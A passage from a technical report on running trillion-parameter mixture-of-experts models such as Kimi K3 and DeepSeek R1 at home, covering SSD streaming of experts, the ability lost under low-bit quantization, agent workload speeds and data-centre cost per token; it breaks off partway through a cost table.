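WASTE also avoids rebuilding the weights before it uses them. For each group of eight inputs, it calculates the result for every entry in the lists once. Then, for each group of weights, it looks up three of those results and adds them instead of doing eight multiplications. On the 48-billion-parameter model, this and other improvements cut the time per token from 2.15 seconds to about 0.12.

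### Where the three seconds went

WASTE needs about 17 GB of experts for each token. The MacBook's internal SSD reads 12.78 GB per second with this access pattern, so reading them alone should take about 1.3 seconds. If K3 were a dense model, WASTE would have to read nearly the whole file for each token, which would take more than 80 seconds.

The laptop actually generated 0.32 tokens per second, or one token about every 3.1 seconds. According to measurements quoted in the discussion on Moonshot AI's page, reading experts from the SSD took 53.5% of that time, or about 1.7 seconds, so the SSD was working fairly close to its limit. Computing with the experts took another 20%, and one type of attention layer took 14.5%. Even if reading had taken no time, the laptop would still have needed about 1.4 seconds per token, so a faster SSD could not have raised its speed above about 0.7 tokens per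 second.

The team had planned to keep the file on an external SSD, but it delivered only 0.94 GB per second when they tested it with expert-sized reads from scattered positions. At that speed, reading the experts for one token would take about 18 seconds, much longer than with the drive they used. Bambini blames the USB connection in the enclosure for the low speed.

Based on the smaller model, Bambini had expected 1 to 1.5 tokens per second, three to five times the actual speed. He explains that the forecast didn't allow enough for calculation time or for the size of the part that stays in memory, which leaves less room for experts. The forecast was wrong even though the team knew the drive and could measure a related model. People who estimate home speeds for an unreleased model from the size of its experts alone could easily make the same mistake.

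### Why more cache made it slower

WASTE uses spare memory to cache experts it has already read. A larger cache holds more experts, and each one found there saves a read. The developers tested four cache sizes on the 64 GB MacBook in July, and again in August with an improved version.

| Memory for cached experts | Experts found there, July | Tokens per second, July | Tokens per second, August |
|---|---|---|---|
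| 3.3 GB | 0% | 0.31 | 0.56–0.58 |
| 17.3 GB | 13% | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 23.3 GB | 27% | 0.11–0.14 | 0.07–0.09 |
| 29.3 GB | 37% | 0.04 | 0.07–0.08 |

In July the smallest cache was useless. One token needs 17 GB of experts, so WASTE had to discard each expert before the next token could reuse it. A dense model has the same problem when its file is slightly too large for memory. With a cache larger than 17 GB, some experts stayed in memory for the next token, but the program became much slower because it was using so much memory that macOS had begun to compress some of it and move some to disk. An expert that WASTE counted as in memory could then actually be on the SSD.

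The method therefore needs spare memory beyond what the program itself uses. A Mac with 128 GB could hold several tokens' worth of experts and would probably benefit from doing so.

### Later gains on the same laptop

By 10 August the developers had renamed the program. *WARP* (SQLite Cloud, 2026) gives 0.45 to 0.62 tokens per second for K3 on the same MacBook, up to nearly twice the original speed, and 27 seconds for the answer about Rome. Much of the improvement seems to come from predicting which experts the next layer will use and starting to fetch them while the laptop calculates the current layer. K3's own routing step still determines which experts are used, so a wrong prediction wastes time but doesn't change the answer.

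Users can also make K3 use fewer experts per token than the default 16. Using 12 raised the speed from 0.59 to 0.70 tokens per second, and using 8 raised it to 0.89. In the few prompts the developers tried, the model continued the text the same way with 8 experts as with 16. With 4 experts the speed reached 1.06 tokens per second, but the model stopped following the prompt within a few tokens.

The developers tried to save memory by storing the shared weights at 3 bits as well. This freed more than 6 GB, but the quality of the text collapsed, and the program became slower because the weights took longer to unpack. Bambini explains that Moonshot had trained K3 to tolerate compression of its experts but not of its other weights. About 27 GB therefore has to stay in memory for now.

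Another program, Deltafin, streams K3's experts to a MacBook Pro. Daily News' *Running the 2.8T Parameter Kimi K3 Model on a MacBook Pro* reports that its speed ranges from one token per second to one per minute, depending on the drives. The laptops are similar in each case, so the difference comes more from storage than from the model.

### Workstations and a cluster

Two early runs on much larger machines had very different results. Both accounts come from short summaries of users' posts and are less reliable than the WASTE measurements. Daily News' *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* describes a workstation with a Threadripper PRO processor, 512 GB of memory and two RTX 6000 graphics cards, which generated 0.23 tokens per second, slower than the laptop. At its published precision, K3 is at least twice the size of the machine's memory, so llama.cpp was probably fetching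 much of it from disk, without WASTE's arrangement of one read per expert.

The other machine had 768 GB of memory and two RTX 5090 cards, and generated about 4 tokens per second, according to Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second*. Its owner used a copy of K3 at roughly 2 bits per weight. One such file, listed in GrEarl's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, is 865 GiB, slightly more than the 832 GiB of the machine's memory and cards combined. Another, listed in Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, is 802 GiB (861 GB) and would just fit. In either case, nearly all the weights could stay in memory once the program had read them. This would explain why the owner saw the speed rise during the run, since with memory mapping the first use of each expert requires reading it from disk.

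The difference between 0.23 and 4 tokens per second therefore comes less from the processors than from how much of the file was in memory. Unsloth's smallest copy of this model, which averages about 1.7 bits per weight, needs 610 GB of memory, so a buyer who can afford 512 GB but not 768 GB may get little for the money.

The fastest home setup held the whole model in memory, so it didn't need to read from disk. In August, *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*, by the hobbyist ciprianveg, described joining sixteen of NVIDIA's small DGX Spark computers, eight of which belonged to a brother. Their combined 2 TB of memory was enough for K3 at its published precision. The first tests showed more than 21 tokens per second, but that speed was inflated because the model was repeating itself. The program saves time by guessing several tokens ahead, and repeated text is easy to guess. In normal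 use, the speed was about 15 tokens per second. After more tuning, ciprianveg measured 21 without the repetition on a short text, and 11 once the conversation had reached 120,000 tokens.

| Machine | Where the weights were | Tokens per second | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro, 64 GB, July | mostly on the SSD | 0.32–0.34 | Bambini |
| The same MacBook, August | mostly on the SSD | 0.45–0.62 | *WARP* |
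| Workstation, 512 GB and two cards | probably in memory and on disk | 0.23 | Daily News |
| Workstation, 768 GB and two cards | nearly all in memory | about 4 | Daily News |
| Sixteen DGX Sparks | in memory | 15, later 21 | ciprianveg |
| Eight B200 data-centre GPUs | in memory | 17.5–17.8 | GrEarl |

The last row comes from someone who rented a cloud server to test GrEarl's 2-bit file. For a single user, the sixteen small computers were about as fast as a server with eight NVIDIA data-centre GPUs. However, that server was running an unfinished version of llama.cpp and could do far better with many users at once. Smaller clusters may be enough for compressed copies. Alonso's *Kimi K3 QSRT K2* offers a 2-bit version meant for six to eight Sparks.

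### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, in early November 2026. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it has the same 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters as K3. At 4 bits it takes up about 1.4 TB, and 问舟 considers it practically impossible to run on a single machine with consumer graphics cards. K3 was just as large in July, yet a laptop ran it, though very slowly.

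K3.1 Pro replaces some of K3's attention layers with a different kind. WASTE supports only two kinds of attention, so its developers would have to add a third before it could run the new model correctly. If the arrangement of experts is unchanged, WASTE should still read about 17 GB from disk for each token and run at a similar speed on the same laptop.

### Any output, but not yet a conversation

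To get any output from K3, a person needs a computer with at least 29 GB of memory and a little over 1 TB of free space on a fast internal SSD, though the developers recommend 64 GB of memory. Getting any output at all from a mixture-of-experts model therefore now requires very little hardware, and the remaining limit is the size of the SSD.

The laptop is still much too slow for conversation. At 0.6 tokens per second, a 100-word answer takes nearly four minutes, and K3 adds to the wait by writing out its reasoning first. In July the MacBook processed its prompt at 0.47 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token prompt would have taken 35 minutes to produce the first word of a response. Bambini calls the run "primarily a technical result".

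To generate text as fast as a person reads, about 5 tokens per second, the program would have to fetch 85 GB of experts per second, nearly seven times what the MacBook's SSD can deliver. It would also have to finish all its other work for each token in well under 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds in July. Better prediction and caching can reduce the amount read from the SSD, but a nearly sevenfold reduction would probably require far more memory, which streaming was meant to avoid. Among the home machines in the table, only the cluster of sixteen Sparks generated text faster than a person reads.

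## How much ability a compressed model keeps

Most people who ran R1 or K3 at home ran a compressed copy. The low-floor view holds only if such a copy is nearly as able as the original, which depends mostly on the number of bits per weight. In tests, compressed models lose almost nothing at 8 bits and usually a point or two at 4. Below 3 bits, the results range from a small loss to complete failure, and K3 has to be compressed to below 3 bits to fit in less than a terabyte.

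### Why rounding every weight alike fails

At 1.58 bits, each weight can take only three values instead of the sixteen possible at 4 bits, because 2 to the power of 1.58 is about 3. In the earlier block of LLaMA weights, the largest weight was 0.070. If the three values are −0.070, 0 and 0.070, 0.034 becomes 0 and −0.048 becomes −0.070. A weight can be off by as much as 0.035, seven times the largest error at 4 bits. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so errors in the early layers of R1 affect all the later ones.

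A week after R1's release, Unsloth's *Run DeepSeek R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* (2025) reported that rounding every layer this coarsely made the model endlessly repeat a few words, such as "Colours with dark". Unsloth avoided this by using mixed precision, which gives more bits to the parts of a model that are sensitive to rounding. Its smallest file is 131 GB, compared with 720 GB for the original.

| Part of R1 | Share of weights | Bits per weight |
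|---|---|---|
| Routing step and normalisation | very small | 32 |
| First three layers, which have no experts to choose from | 0.5% | 4 or 6 |
| Shared experts | 1.5% | 6 |
| Attention | under 5% | 4 or 6 |
| Most of the chosen experts | about 88% | about 1.58 |

Storing the parameters that R1 uses for every token at 6 bits instead of 1.58 adds only about 9 GB, because they make up 17 billion of its 671 billion parameters. An error in these parameters affects every token, while R1 uses each of its other experts for only about 3% of tokens on average. But more than half of the parameters that R1 uses for any one token still come from the heavily rounded experts, so the protection is incomplete.

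Unsloth also protected one matrix inside the experts of the first few layers. An expert has three matrices and combines them like this, where x is its input and f is a simple function:

output = [f(x · W_gate) × (x · W_up)] · W_down

Multiplying the two results in the brackets can produce very large numbers, and W_down scales them back down. Unsloth cites research that found nearly all of a model's most sensitive weights in these W_down matrices.

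People use the same approach at higher precision. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) uses a 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 that stores only the routed experts at 4 bits and keeps attention and the shared experts at 16 bits.

### Unsloth's own test of R1

Unsloth compared its files by prompting each one three times to generate the game Flappy Bird in Python. It marked the attempts on ten criteria, such as whether the colours were random and whether the program ran.

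| Mixed precision | Score | Same bits for all layers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 GB | 69.2% | 133 GB | 0% |
| 158 GB | 90.8% | 149 GB | 16.7% |
| 183 GB | 91.7% | 175 GB | 61.7% |

The difference at the smallest size is too large to be chance, so the test is good evidence for mixed precision, but it is much weaker evidence that the small files are nearly as good as R1. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* reports that none of the three programs from the 131 GB version ran as written. Each contained an error such as "score =!inc", which Unsloth had to remove before it could judge the rest. The 183 GB version scored slightly higher than the 158 GB version, even though only two of its three programs ran and all three from the smaller version did. With three attempts per file, that difference in score is not meaningful.

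Unsloth made the files, chose the criteria and gave the marks, including half marks for details such as how fast the bird accelerated. Flappy Bird is also a poor test of whether a model can write something new, since many programmers have published their own versions and R1 had probably seen some of them in training. The biggest problem is that Unsloth did not score the original R1. It shows a game made on DeepSeek's website but did not mark it, so readers cannot tell from the 69.2% how much ability R1 lost in compression.

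### Independent tests at 8 and 4 bits

There is little dispute that models keep nearly all their ability at 8 bits. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, most of them distilled from R1, on mathematics, science and programming. When they stored the weights, the key-value cache and the intermediate results at 8 bits, scores fell by less than one point with the best method. DeepSeek published R1 and V3 themselves at 8 bits, so storing them at that precision doesn't compress them.

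The main independent test of the full R1 and V3 comes from the telecoms company China Unicom. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares compressed files with the original models on nine benchmarks, including AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. The overall score is a weighted average of all nine.

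| Model and file | Average bits | Overall | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, original | 8 | 85.8 | 77.5 | 64.2 |
| R1, llama.cpp 4-bit | 4.8 | 85.2 | 75.4 | 62.4 |
| R1, llama.cpp 3-bit | 3.8 | 84.3 | 72.5 | 62.0 |
| R1, China Unicom's mixed 3-bit | 3.6 | 85.5 | 75.4 | 63.2 |
| R1, Unsloth's 212 GB file | 2.7 | 85.0 | 75.8 | 61.4 |
| V3, original | 8 | 75.5 | 38.3 | 36.2 |
| V3, llama.cpp 4-bit | 4.8 | 75.8 | 41.7 | 37.4 |
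| V3, llama.cpp 2-bit | 2.9 | 68.7 | 15.4 | 29.1 |

At 4 bits, R1 lost less than 1% of its overall score and V3 lost nothing. People who ran R1 at 4 bits on servers and Macs therefore had a model that performed almost as well as the original, at least on questions of this kind. The AIME results are imprecise because the test has only 30 questions and scores varied by several points between attempts.

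Results for other models are similar. Liu and colleagues found that storing weights at 4 bits, with the better of two common methods, lowered the distilled Qwen models' scores by between 0 and 1.6 points. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), published by the large Korean model's developers, reports that going from 8 to 4 bits cut the memory needed from 646 to 370 GB and the average score from 78.95 to 78.19, though scores on two mathematics tests fell by about 2.5 points each. Some models do worse. *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, by kaitchup, gives the example of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which deteriorates noticeably at 4 bits, while Qwen2, from around the same time, holds up well.

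### Below 3 bits

In the China Unicom tests, Unsloth's file for R1 was smaller than llama.cpp's 2-bit file for V3, yet R1 lost only 0.9% of its overall score while V3 lost 8.9%. V3's AIME score fell by more than half. Unsloth's format stores the attention matrices at 4 to 6 bits, while llama.cpp's stores most of them at 2 or 3 and uses more bits for the experts' W_down matrices. This fits Unsloth's account of which parts matter, but Zhao and colleagues at China Unicom did not test both formats on the same model, so the models themselves may account for some of the difference.

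The 212 GB file is the best evidence that a model can go below 3 bits and stay nearly the same. It is also the largest of the four that Unsloth published that January, and the result doesn't carry over to the 131 GB file, which has far fewer bits per weight. (These sizes appear to be in GiB. At 2.7 bits, 671 billion weights take 226 GB, or 211 GiB, so the "131 GB" file probably takes about 141 GB.)

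Evidence for still fewer bits comes from smaller models. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Adaptive Mixture-of-Experts via Low-Rank Compensation* (2025), rounding all experts to 2 bits cut the average accuracy of Mixtral 8x7B, an older mixture-of-experts model, from 70.0% to 34.4%. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), which used a different method and set of tests, reports a smaller fall for the same model, from 72.7% to 58.7%. Giving some experts more bits than others raised the score to 62.6% at the same file size and to 68.4% at an average of 2.5 bits, still clearly below the original.

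Newer methods do better near 2 bits. *RTAQ* (2026) reports that two Qwen models with 35 and 80 billion parameters kept 97.7% of their average accuracy in mathematics, reasoning and programming. At 1.5 bits, close to the 131 GB file's average, even good methods lose a lot of accuracy. *ProQuant* (2026) reports average scores of 67.3 and 60.9 for its method on two models of 30 to 35 billion parameters, one of which scored 80.9 uncompressed.

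R1 might tolerate 1.58 bits better than these models because it is about twenty times larger. Liu and colleagues found that at 3 bits, the distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters lost over 10 points and the one with 32 billion lost about 3. In *Right On Q* (2026), compressing Qwen3-1.7B to 2 bits lowered its average score from 67.6 to 45.2 with the best method and to 2.5 with a standard one.

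Compressed models lose more accuracy on harder problems. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) reports an average decline of 7.2% on primary-school mathematics and 15.2% on a harder mathematics test. Easy benchmarks would therefore understate the loss for the people most interested in a frontier model, who want it for hard problems. The training method may matter too. Liu and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME problems at 3 bits, compared with 10 for a distilled model of the same size. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it examples to imitate, and DeepSeek also used it to train R1.

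A heavily compressed model can still be the best choice for a given computer. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a model whose developers stored the experts at about 2 bits so that it would fit in 24 GB, then trained it further to recover some accuracy. They call the compression "lossy by design" because they wanted the most accurate model of that size, however far it fell from the uncompressed version. That aim is sensible for someone choosing a model to run at home, but the example gives little support to the low-floor view, which concerns a particular set of weights.

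### Models released in 4-bit form

The first step in compressing R1 was easy because DeepSeek had published it at 8 bits. Going to 4 bits saved more than 300 GB with almost no loss of ability. Moonshot AI had already made that saving when it released K3, which took up 1.42 TB instead of the about 2.8 TB it would take at 8 bits. According to its announcement, the company used quantization-aware training from the stage at which the model learns from examples of good responses. This method rounds the weights during training so that the model learns to work with the rounded values.

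Anyone with enough memory can therefore run exactly the model that the developer tested. InfoQ (2025) quotes the programmer Awni Hannun, who ran the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking in its original 4-bit format on two M3 Ultra Macs and reported "no loss in quality". People with less memory are worse off than they were with R1, because any further compression takes K3 below 4 bits per weight. A copy of K3 smaller than 1 TB averages fewer than 2.9 bits per weight, and one that fits in a Mac with 512 GB averages fewer than 1.5.

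A file's name can misstate how many bits most of its weights use. Unsloth's "8-bit" K3 takes 1.56 TB, only 50 GB more than its "4-bit" version, because both keep the experts at the 4 bits in which Moonshot released them. In the discussion on Moonshot AI's page, WASTE's developers report a 19.4% error in the expert weights after their own compression to 3 bits.

Errors in the weights don't directly measure lost ability, and a test on a related model suggests that the loss can be moderate. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) tested compression on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that Moonshot also released at 4 bits. Converting its experts to another 4-bit format kept 99.4% of the average score on six short benchmarks. Setting half of the expert weights to zero as well, which brings the average below 3 bits, kept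 96.1% with the paper's own method and 82% to 91% with older ones. On a test of school mathematics, the score fell from 94.4% to 88.7%, so the model made about twice as many mistakes. Part of the loss may come from storing the intermediate results at 4 bits too.

### What the K3 figures measure

Unsloth published a test of its compressed copies of K3, in which it gave the original and each copy the same text and compared their predictions for the next token at every position.

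| File | Average bits per weight | Same most likely token | KL divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 594 GB | 1.7 | 78.9% | 0.56 | 2.58 |
| 711 GB | 2.0 | 84.1% | 0.38 | 2.13 |
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.18 | 1.74 |
| 1,560 GB, lossless | 4.5 | 100% | 0 | 1.46 |

The third column gives the share of positions at which the copy and the original K3 rated the same token most likely. Unsloth calls this "accuracy", but the original can itself be wrong. Many disagreements are harmless, such as a choice between "large" and "big". With Moonshot's recommended settings, K3 also picks tokens partly at random, so two runs of the original would often differ too.

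KL divergence takes all the probabilities into account. If the original gives a token the probability p and the copy gives it q, then

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Suppose the original model gives one word a probability of 80% and another 20%. A copy that gives each word 50% has a divergence of 0.19, about the average for the 861 GB file. A copy that gives the first word 29% and the second 71% has a divergence of 0.56, the average for the 594 GB file. In practice, each file's average combines many positions where the probabilities barely change with some where they change a lot. *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* (2026) puts typical 4-bit files between 0.01 and 0.05, so both files are much further from their original than a typical 4-bit copy.

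Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. Dividing 1 by the perplexity gives the typical probability that the model assigned to the actual next token. This was 69% for the original K3, 58% for the 861 GB copy and 39% for the 594 GB copy. Unsloth doesn't name the text, but it was probably something predictable, such as code, because the original's perplexity of 1.46 is very low for ordinary prose. On text that easy to predict, disagreeing with the original at one position in five is a considerable change.

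These figures don't show whether a copy can finish a task, and the benchmark scores on Unsloth's page are for the original K3. Kaitchup warns that a small change in perplexity can hide a large difference in real performance. The figures are more useful for identifying broken files. Unsloth reports that another publisher's 619 GB copy has a perplexity of 54.6, about 21 times that of Unsloth's own smaller file.

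A compressed model can also score well on tests despite low agreement with the original. The Hugging Face page *Kimi K3 GGUF* offers a copy of only 330 GB, which agrees with the original on 73.7% of tokens. Its publisher reports that the copy matches the full model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The copy reportedly scored 92.5% against the full model's 96% on the math test AIME, and 79.5% against 85% on the knowledge test MMLU. If these figures are accurate, the copy loses much less ability than the agreement rate suggests. But the publisher tested its own file and has not explained how it compressed the model. The file has less than one bit per weight, so it must omit some weights or store them in groups.

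### Small differences over long outputs

Each token a model generates becomes part of its input, so one different token can change everything after it. If agreement at each position were independent, the 861 GB copy would produce the same ten tokens as the original about 36% of the time, and the 594 GB copy about 9%. Either copy's output would usually differ from the original's within a sentence. This difference alone does not make the output worse, because a proof or a program can be written correctly in many ways.

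Mistakes do harm when the model fails to correct them. Unsloth noted that its 131 GB version of R1 occasionally produced one wrong token in about 8,000. If such errors occurred independently and at a constant rate, a 1,000-token answer would have an 88% chance of containing none. For the drawing that took Willison's smaller model about 25,500 tokens, the chance would be 4%. Errors that spoiled nearly every long task would therefore barely affect scores on short benchmarks.

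Models can correct their earlier mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic for reasoning that a later step can check. However, Liu and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped compressed models less than uncompressed ones, and they suspect that errors accumulate. Unsloth's 212 GB version of R1 still did well on AIME, where reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens per problem.

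### Testing agents side by side

Agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, are a harder test of compression. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on customer-service tasks with weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The final scores hardly changed, but 4-bit compression increased the share of one model's calls that were to tools it did not have, from 19.5% to 38.3%.

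That model, Gemma-4-31B, still solved about as many tasks as it did at 16 bits because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results allowing only two failures, the difference between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. The compressed model made nearly all the same kinds of mistakes as the original, but more often. Qwen-3.6, which rarely called a wrong tool at 16 bits, was hardly affected. Compression did not appear to do more damage later in a task, which is evidence against the idea that a compressed model gets steadily worse as the text grows.

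Coding agents show a similar pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant loss at 4 bits on 115 competition problems. However, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, fell from solving 13.9% of the problems to about 11%, and with so few successes the test could easily miss a real loss. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 17 problems at 16 bits without running any code, and 10 by testing and revising its program. With one 4-bit method, it solved none without running code and 25 by testing and revising. A person running the compressed version would get nearly as many solutions but wait longer for many of them.

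All these agents had at most 35 billion parameters and at least 4 bits per weight. The dispute over K3 concerns a model eighty times larger, compressed to about 2 bits per weight. Settling it would require testing the original K3 and the 594 GB and 861 GB copies on the same long tasks, such as several hours of work on a large program, and counting failed steps as well as finished tasks. The prompts and scoring rules would have to match exactly, because *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) found that whether an 8-bit or 4-bit agent did better depended on the prompt and on which tasks were counted.

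The test would also need many runs. Jang and colleagues used 456 per version, but even with that many, chance alone can produce a difference of nearly six percentage points if a model succeeds about 70% of the time. At 4 tokens per second, the speed of the workstation with 768 GB of memory, 456 tasks of 100,000 tokens each would take about 130 days for one copy of K3. The original K3 would also need a much larger machine, so hobbyists are unlikely to settle the question on their own machines.

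## What work can be done at home speeds

The high-floor view treats a few tokens per second as a demonstration. Whether that is fair depends on the job, and anyone can estimate how long a job takes:

time = tokens read ÷ reading speed + tokens written ÷ writing speed

Suppose someone gives a model 50,000 tokens of faulty code, and the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and repairs. Hardware Corner reports that DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits reads 24 tokens per second and writes 6 to 7 on the two-processor server. At the higher writing speed, reading takes 35 minutes and writing takes 48, so the whole job takes nearly an hour and a half. Few people would sit and wait that long, but many would be glad to leave the job running and come back to the result.

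A Mac cluster is faster. The four M3 Ultra Macs that Geerling tested wrote 32.5 tokens per second with DeepSeek V3.1, which cuts the writing to 10 minutes. Hardware Corner measured a single M3 Ultra reading a long prompt at 69 tokens per second. At that speed, reading adds 12 minutes, or less if the four Macs share the work well. Apple reports that four Macs with the newer M5 Ultra write over 36 tokens per second with Muse Spark Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Writing would then take about 9 minutes, and reading would take under 3 if the M5 Ultra's best speedup in reading also holds for this model.

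### How long texts slow the work down

These estimates use speeds that people measured on fairly short texts, and the example is a long one. Hardware Corner's three measurements of V3 on one M3 Ultra fit a simple rule almost exactly:

time per token ≈ 47 milliseconds + 8 milliseconds for every 1,000 tokens of text so far

At 60,000 tokens, halfway through the writing in the example, the rule gives 527 milliseconds per token. At that rate, the 20,000 tokens would take almost three hours, compared with 16 minutes at the Mac's speed on a short text. The job would fail before then, because the software apparently stored the full keys and values, which would take up about 300 GB, and the Mac doesn't have room for them alongside the model.

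Two linked Macs also slowed down as the text grew longer. In *Exo turns a stack of Macs into one AI supercomputer*, Valiukas reports another tester's results for R1 at 8 bits on two M3 Ultras with 512 GB each. They generated 18.6 tokens per second after 442 tokens of text, 15.4 after 1,074 and 6.4 after 13,140, and ran out of memory at 16,000.

Better software can avoid most of the loss. With DeepSeek's compressed cache, an M3 Ultra at 60,000 tokens would need at least 39 milliseconds per token for the attention arithmetic and about 5 to read the cache. The total time per token would be around 90 milliseconds, so the writing would take half an hour. Newer models also seem to lose less speed. The sixteen DGX Sparks that ran Kimi K3 still generated 11 tokens per second after 120,000 tokens.

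Hardware Corner gives no speeds for the two-processor server beyond 2,000 tokens, but reports that the server slows dramatically past 20,000, so the hour and a half is a minimum. It recommends the server for short conversations rather than long programming sessions.

### What a coding agent reads and writes

A coding agent works in turns. It reads a file or runs a test, then uses the result to decide what to do next. At each turn, the program sends the model the whole conversation so far. vLLM (2026) describes AgentX, a benchmark that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis built from recordings of real coding sessions. The median session has 43 turns, and the median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 tokens of output.

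Rereading all that input on every turn would mean processing about 6.1 million tokens per session, which would take the two-processor server almost three days. Agents are practical only because the program can keep the key-value cache from the previous turn and process just the new tokens. In AgentX, the model has already processed more than 96% of the input, which leaves at most 5,700 new tokens per turn. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives a theoretical limit of 99.2% for the median, which would leave about 1,100 new tokens.

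With those figures, the server takes between two and five minutes per turn and between 80 minutes and three and a half hours per session. These estimates are rough because they multiply medians, and the server would be slower with so much text in its cache. For the four M5 Ultra Macs, the same calculation gives about 30 seconds per turn at worst, or 22 minutes for the session, again without counting the slowdown. Someone could work alongside an agent at that pace. In 44% of the sessions, the agent also started helpers, typically four. A data centre can run these side by side, while a home machine has to run them in turn or at reduced speed.

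Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes sessions with shorter inputs, averaging about 27,000 tokens per request, and home machines would do much better on those. But commercial speed standards are demanding. The lowest service level in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) requires 20 tokens per second for each agent and a first token within 10 seconds in 95% of requests. The two-processor server reads 240 tokens in 10 seconds, about a page of code.

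A home user also can't tell in advance how long an agent will take. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software faults. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, nearly all of them input. The fault that took the most tokens needed about 7 million more than the one that took the fewest. On the same fault, the longest run used twice as many tokens as the shortest on average, and 30 times as many in extreme cases.

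Kimi-K2, whose weights anyone can download, used the most tokens of the eight models and solved the fewest problems. It used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, which adds hours to each task at home speeds. The longest runs on a fault were no more successful than those of medium length, because the agents often spent the extra tokens viewing and editing the same files again. Stopping a run that has gone on too long therefore probably sacrifices little.

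### Why a data centre gets more from each machine

All these home machines serve one person. A data centre answers many people with each pass over the weights, a practice called batching. According to SemiAnalysis, batching makes each user wait longer but costs far less per person. In one of its tests, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

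A mixture-of-experts model needs a large batch before this pays off. As Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains, different users' tokens go to different experts, so at first the processor has to read nearly as many extra weights as it gains tokens. If V3 chose its experts at random, the share of them that a batch of B tokens needs would be

1 − (1 − 8/256)^B

which is 3% for one token, 22% for eight and 87% for 64. Counting the weights that serve every token, 64 users would require about 16 times as much reading as one, so each byte read would yield only four times as much text. With 700 users the processor reads practically the whole model, which is 18 times as much as for one user, and gets 700 tokens for it.

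Real servers gain more than this from moderate batches, because fixed delays take up much of the time when there is only one user. In *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), a vendor's test of DeepSeek V3.1 on eight GPUs, a single request ran at 38 tokens per second. Sixty-four simultaneous requests ran at a combined 865 tokens per second, nearly 23 times as much, though each ran at about a third of the single-request speed.

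An owner can also batch jobs at home, but gains less from it. Reading a prompt already involves processing many tokens at once, as batching does, so a machine that reads at 24 tokens per second can't write much faster than that in total, however many answers it works on at once. Batching might therefore raise the two-processor server's total writing speed from 7 tokens per second to about 20, and the M3 Ultra's from about 20 to 70 or 80.

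### Tokens per day and cost per million

*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025), an English version of DeepSeek's own account, describes the company's service over the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025. The service processed 608 billion input tokens, 56% of them from a cache on disk, and generated 168 billion output tokens. It used an average of 227 servers, each with eight H800 GPUs, and individual users got 20 to 22 tokens per second. One M3 Ultra is at least as fast with a short prompt, but DeepSeek's service was generating more than 90,000 answers at any moment, about 400 per server.

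DeepSeek's *open infra index* reports that each server reads 73,700 tokens per second or writes 14,800, with separate groups of servers for reading and writing. At those rates, the day's input needs 95 servers and the output needs 131, for a total of 226, close to the 227 that DeepSeek reported.

At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the day cost $87,072, or 52 cents per million tokens written, including the cost of reading the input. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* notes that DeepSeek's actual revenue was well below the figure used to calculate its headline profit margin of 545%, but the cost per token doesn't depend on revenue.

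Other people could soon do nearly the same. In May 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* reported processing 52,300 input tokens and generating 22,300 output tokens per second per server, using open software on 96 H100 GPUs of the kind available to rent. The method was public by then, but it required far more hardware than people have at home.

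SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives more recent figures, from tests up to May 2026 in which each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. When every user got 50 tokens per second, each H200 GPU processed 982 tokens per second, input and output combined. The table compares eight of these GPUs with two home machines on the same mix of input and output. The home costs are based on running the machine day and night for three years, with electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

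| Machine | Answers at once | Tokens per day, read and written | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-processor server, $6,000 | 1 | 1.6 million | $4.20 |
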